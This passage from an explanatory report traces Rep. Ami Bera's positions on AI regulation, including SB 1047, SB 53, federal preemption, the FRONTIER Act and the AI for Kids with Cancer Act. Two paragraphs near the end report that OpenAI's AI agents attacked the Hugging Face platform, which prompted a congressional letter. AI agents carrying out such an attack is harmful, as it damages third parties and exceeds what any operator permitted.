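A year earlier, he had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, California's most prominent AI bill. The two positions can be reconciled. Bera called for national rules in both February and September 2025, and in September he proposed using state laws as a first draft. In the veto letter, he opposed one bill but did not deny that states could regulate AI. Lofgren and Eshoo went further in a letter of 19 August 2024, writing that states should defer to Congress on the subjects SB 1047 covered, but Bera did not sign that letter.

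Fierce Healthcare's examples of California's AI laws include the limit on insurers and a requirement to tell patients when AI has written clinical messages to them. Colorado's law targets discrimination in high-stakes decisions. These laws govern particular uses of AI, as the Task Force recommended, but Bera did not specify which laws he had in mind. He also said that California's delegation had worked with the legislature to promote state AI laws, an account that omits the delegation's best-known intervention.

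Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. On 26 November, Bera was one of 81 signers of a letter to congressional leaders led by Doris Matsui, a fellow Democrat from Sacramento. Matsui (2025) and the other signers called SB 53 a "common-sense framework" that protects the public without slowing innovation or overburdening smaller developers. Of the eight members who had opposed SB 1047, only Bera and Khanna signed the letter, although Eshoo and Cárdenas had left Congress by then.

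Both bills dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest models, so the complaint about hypothetical dangers would apply to either. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. SB 1047 would also have required developers to prevent harm and made them liable if they failed. A member of Congress could consistently support the disclosure rules and oppose the liability. Bera has not publicly explained his reasons. His signature is modest evidence that he supports SB 53, since the letter is mostly about something else and praises the law in only a few sentences.

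The letter was mainly about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Its signers opposed reviving the moratorium through the annual defence bill. They also opposed a planned executive order under which the Justice Department would challenge state AI laws in court and agencies would withhold broadband money from states that kept them. They cited suicides linked to chatbots, a more serious form of the danger Bera had raised in 2024 when he spoke of artificial companions.

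They objected to blocking state laws while no meaningful federal protection existed, and they offered to work on federal legislation. Together with Bera's preference for one framework over 50, this suggests he might accept preemption if strong federal rules came with it, though he has not set out his terms.

### The record to December 2026

Two proposals in Congress in 2026 could have prompted Bera to state his position more clearly. One, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted certain state AI laws for three years. State lawmakers objected to it in a June letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). No statement by Bera on the bill has been found.

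Obernolte introduced the other bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It would require the largest AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report dangerous incidents, with lighter duties for smaller companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. This is close to what Bera had said he wanted, and it came from the Task Force's chairman, but no record has emerged of Bera supporting or opposing it. Ripon Advance counts five original cosponsors but names only Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan, so it is unclear from the article whether Bera was one of the other three.

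On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, both Democrats, sent House leaders a letter calling for urgent legislation after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bera did not sign it. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) names all ten signers, six of whom had served with him on the Task Force. His absence does not show that he disagreed, since most of the Task Force's former members did not sign either.

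The attack weakens one argument in the 2024 veto letter because serious cyberattacks involving advanced AI are no longer hypothetical, although this one was far smaller than the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Bera sits on the Intelligence subcommittee that handles cyber matters, but no public comment from him on the attack has been found.

Bera is known to have cosponsored one AI bill from 2026, the AI for Kids with Cancer Act (H.R. 9632). On 9 July he joined Michael McCaul and Mike Kelly, Republicans who chair the Childhood Cancer Caucus with him, in proposing it. According to Ripon Advance's *McCaul, Kelly propose bipartisan AI for Kids with Cancer Act* (2026), the president would appoint a coordinator to find ways for AI to speed up research through the Childhood Cancer Data Initiative, a federal programme. The bill would also encourage the use of AI to make health records and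 insurance claims more useful to researchers designing clinical trials. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.
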